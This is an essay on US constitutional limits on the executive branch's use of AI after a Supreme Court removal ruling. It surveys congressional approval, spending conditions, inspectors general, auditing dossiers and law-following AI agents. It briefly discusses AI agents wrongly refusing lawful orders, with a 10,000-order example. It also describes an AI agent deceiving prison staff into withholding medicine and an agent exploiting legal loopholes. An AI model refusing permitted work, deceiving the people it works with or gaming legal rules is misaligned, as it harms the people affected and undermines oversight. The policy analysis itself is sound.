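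In the summer of 2026, analysts quoted in Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) did not expect Congress to legislate in response to the ruling. Congress had last passed a law directly answering a Supreme Court decision in 2009. Meanwhile, the president loosened an existing limit by implementing Schedule Policy/Career through an executive order published in June 2026, which *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* cites.

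### Why Gorsuch finds broad delegation more troubling now

Gorsuch agreed that the president must be able to remove the commissioners, but he worried about the powers they hold. Congress has let agencies write binding rules and judge disputes, which he considers legislative and judicial work. The president could not easily direct that work while commissioners were protected from removal, but now, Gorsuch wrote, "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand".

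He thought the powers could be more dangerous combined than separately. A company the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but it might not if it also faced a trade commission rule against one of its practices, a workplace safety case, and a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator had just defined. AI could reduce the work such a campaign takes by searching every agency's files for possible violations.

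Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that presidents would control these agencies. He conceded that it might have, since it also gave broad powers to departments whose heads presidents could always dismiss. This concession weakens his account of what Congress intended, but combining the powers is still dangerous.

Because the president can veto legislation, Justice Gorsuch wanted the Supreme Court to act. It could enforce the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its legislative power, require clear statutory authority when an agency claims an extraordinary power, and send more disputes to independent judges and juries. These steps would leave fewer open questions for a preference model to decide. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself, and in 2025 the Court had declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine. In *Justice Gorsuch's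 Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, Torti (2026) instead calls on Congress to assert its own authority over the bureaucracy.

### May Congress regulate the executive's own AI?

Even the unitarian Prakash accepts that Congress creates offices, sets their duties and controls their budgets. If the president has no constitutional right to a particular department, he can hardly have one to a particular kind of software, though a unitarian could argue that choosing how officials and software do their work is part of the president's "general administrative control". Congress already restricts the means a president may use, for example through the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the regular military to enforce domestic law without express authorisation.

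The unitary executive objection to a law is stronger when the law gives someone other than the president the final say over what the president's subordinates do. Congress could more easily defend a ban on using AI to select people for prosecution than a law that let an official outside the president's control write the AI's instructions. The Supreme Court has not decided where the limit lies. Rozenshtein suggests that judges should read Article II to permit congressional regulation of executive AI.

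### Approval before deployment

Rozenshtein also suggests that Congress require agencies to get its authorisation before deploying highly capable AI. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) explains how this might work. Congress would ban AI by default in areas where abuse is especially dangerous, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. It would allow testing and probably exempt narrow systems that pose little risk.

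To deploy anything else in these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its authorised users. Congress could then permit the system by ordinary law, perhaps one that expired after a few years. Employees and vendors who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe would also create a congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party, so that members did not have to rely on the executive's account.

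O'Keefe compares congressional review of a finished AI system to confirming a department head. If one system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who ran the department. Congress can judge a finished system even though it cannot write rules in advance for every choice a developer makes.

The proposal could seriously hamper the executive, because a deadlocked Congress might block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some updates in advance, such as security fixes, but developers release new models every few months, and replacing the underlying model might require another law. The proposal limits this burden because it does not cover many agencies, but that also means it probably would not stop the Transportation Department from using a preference model.

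A unitarian could argue that the Constitution gives the Senate a role in choosing officers but gives Congress none in choosing the president's other assistants. This objection would be strongest for prosecutions and military operations. By relying on ordinary legislation, O'Keefe avoids the kind of legislative veto that the Court struck down in *Chadha*. Congress would first have to get the ban past the president's veto, but once enacted, the ban would reverse Gorsuch's ratchet, because the president would need Congress's agreement to lift it.

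### Purchasing conditions and an inspector general

Congress could attach conditions to the money agencies spend on AI. It might require vendors to explain how their systems work, let auditors inspect those systems, and allow agencies to switch suppliers. The White House already sets some contract terms, but a president can withdraw those without Congress's approval.

Such conditions would raise prices and might drive some vendors away. They could also miss models that agencies build themselves or download for free, as DOGE did with Llama 2, unless Congress applied them to use as well as purchase. Conditions on spending are probably the hardest limits for a unitarian to challenge, though O'Keefe and colleagues treat the extent of Congress's spending power here as an open question. Congress could not safely use that power to fund only models that ignored the president's lawful instructions.

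Without a statute, some limits depend on whether vendors are willing to defend them. O'Keefe reports that on 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Such an order protects the company but does not set general rules for the government's use of AI.

Rozenshtein also proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. Inspections would require little from the executive beyond staff time and records. Keeping the inspector independent would be difficult because, after *Slaughter*, a president could claim the right to dismiss the inspector at will. Congress might answer that an inspector who only investigates and reports does not exercise executive power, a possibility that Roberts left open.

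Congress could avoid that dispute by giving the job to its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, but the executive could refuse to give that office classified records or access to a model. An inspector inside the executive would probably see more but would be easier for the president to fire.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. It would also bar the government from using AI agents in certain sensitive jobs unless the agents had been shown to obey the law reliably. Human agents already have no duty to follow an unlawful instruction, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders.

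*Law-Following AI* gives the example of a state prison warden who punishes a prisoner by having staff withhold his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and deceived the staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because software is not a "person" under the civil rights statute and the state may be immune. Preventing illegal orders would therefore matter more than it does now.

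An agent also has to recognise what is illegal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. Better legal reasoning leaves open how strictly an agent should obey minor rules, and whether it should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose. O'Keefe adds that a clever agent could obey the law and still exploit its loopholes.

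The main drawback would be mistaken refusals of lawful orders. Suppose agents receive 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. If they refuse 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they block nine abuses and about 100 legitimate orders. Having a lawyer review each refusal would reduce the harm but use up some of the time the agents had saved.

The strongest unitary executive objection to AI agents that refuse unlawful orders rests on Executive Order 14215, which makes the president's and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on executive branch employees. An agent that adopted those opinions would rarely refuse the president, while one that applied its own reading of the law could block a lawful policy, and the company that trained it would have influenced that reading. The best reply is that executive power does not include the power to break the law.

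Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring agents to refuse only orders that clearly violate a statute or court ruling. In doubtful cases, a named official could override a refusal in writing. The president would keep control of disputed questions, and a later court or prosecutor would know who gave the order.

### Auditing agencies' AI

Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes adding documentation of AI systems to the record that courts already review. An agency that relied on an AI system for rules or individual decisions would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would describe what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs, how testers tried to make it fail and who is responsible for it, and would list every change to the system.

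The agency would also have to give notice of significant changes, such as an update that made a benefits system deny many more claims, and explain their expected effects, even if no written rule had changed. This process would be quicker than a full rulemaking. If the agency had followed the required audit procedures, a court hearing a challenge would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed.

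For the truck repeal, the dossier would show that the department had used a preference model and how much weight its staff gave to the answer, which would make a contrived explanation easier to expose. But an audit could confirm only that the model predicted the president's wishes well, and those wishes are not evidence about brakes.

Caputo expects audits to become cheaper per decision, because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many cases. Smaller agencies might still struggle to find qualified staff. A supporter of unitary executive theory would find it hard to object to the basic requirements, which resemble procedures agencies already follow.

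Caputo proposes supplementing agencies' own auditors with outside auditors and a central review of the riskiest AI systems, possibly by OIRA. Using OIRA would address unitary executive theorists' concern about presidential control, but the White House could then use the review to make agencies' models fit the president's preferences.
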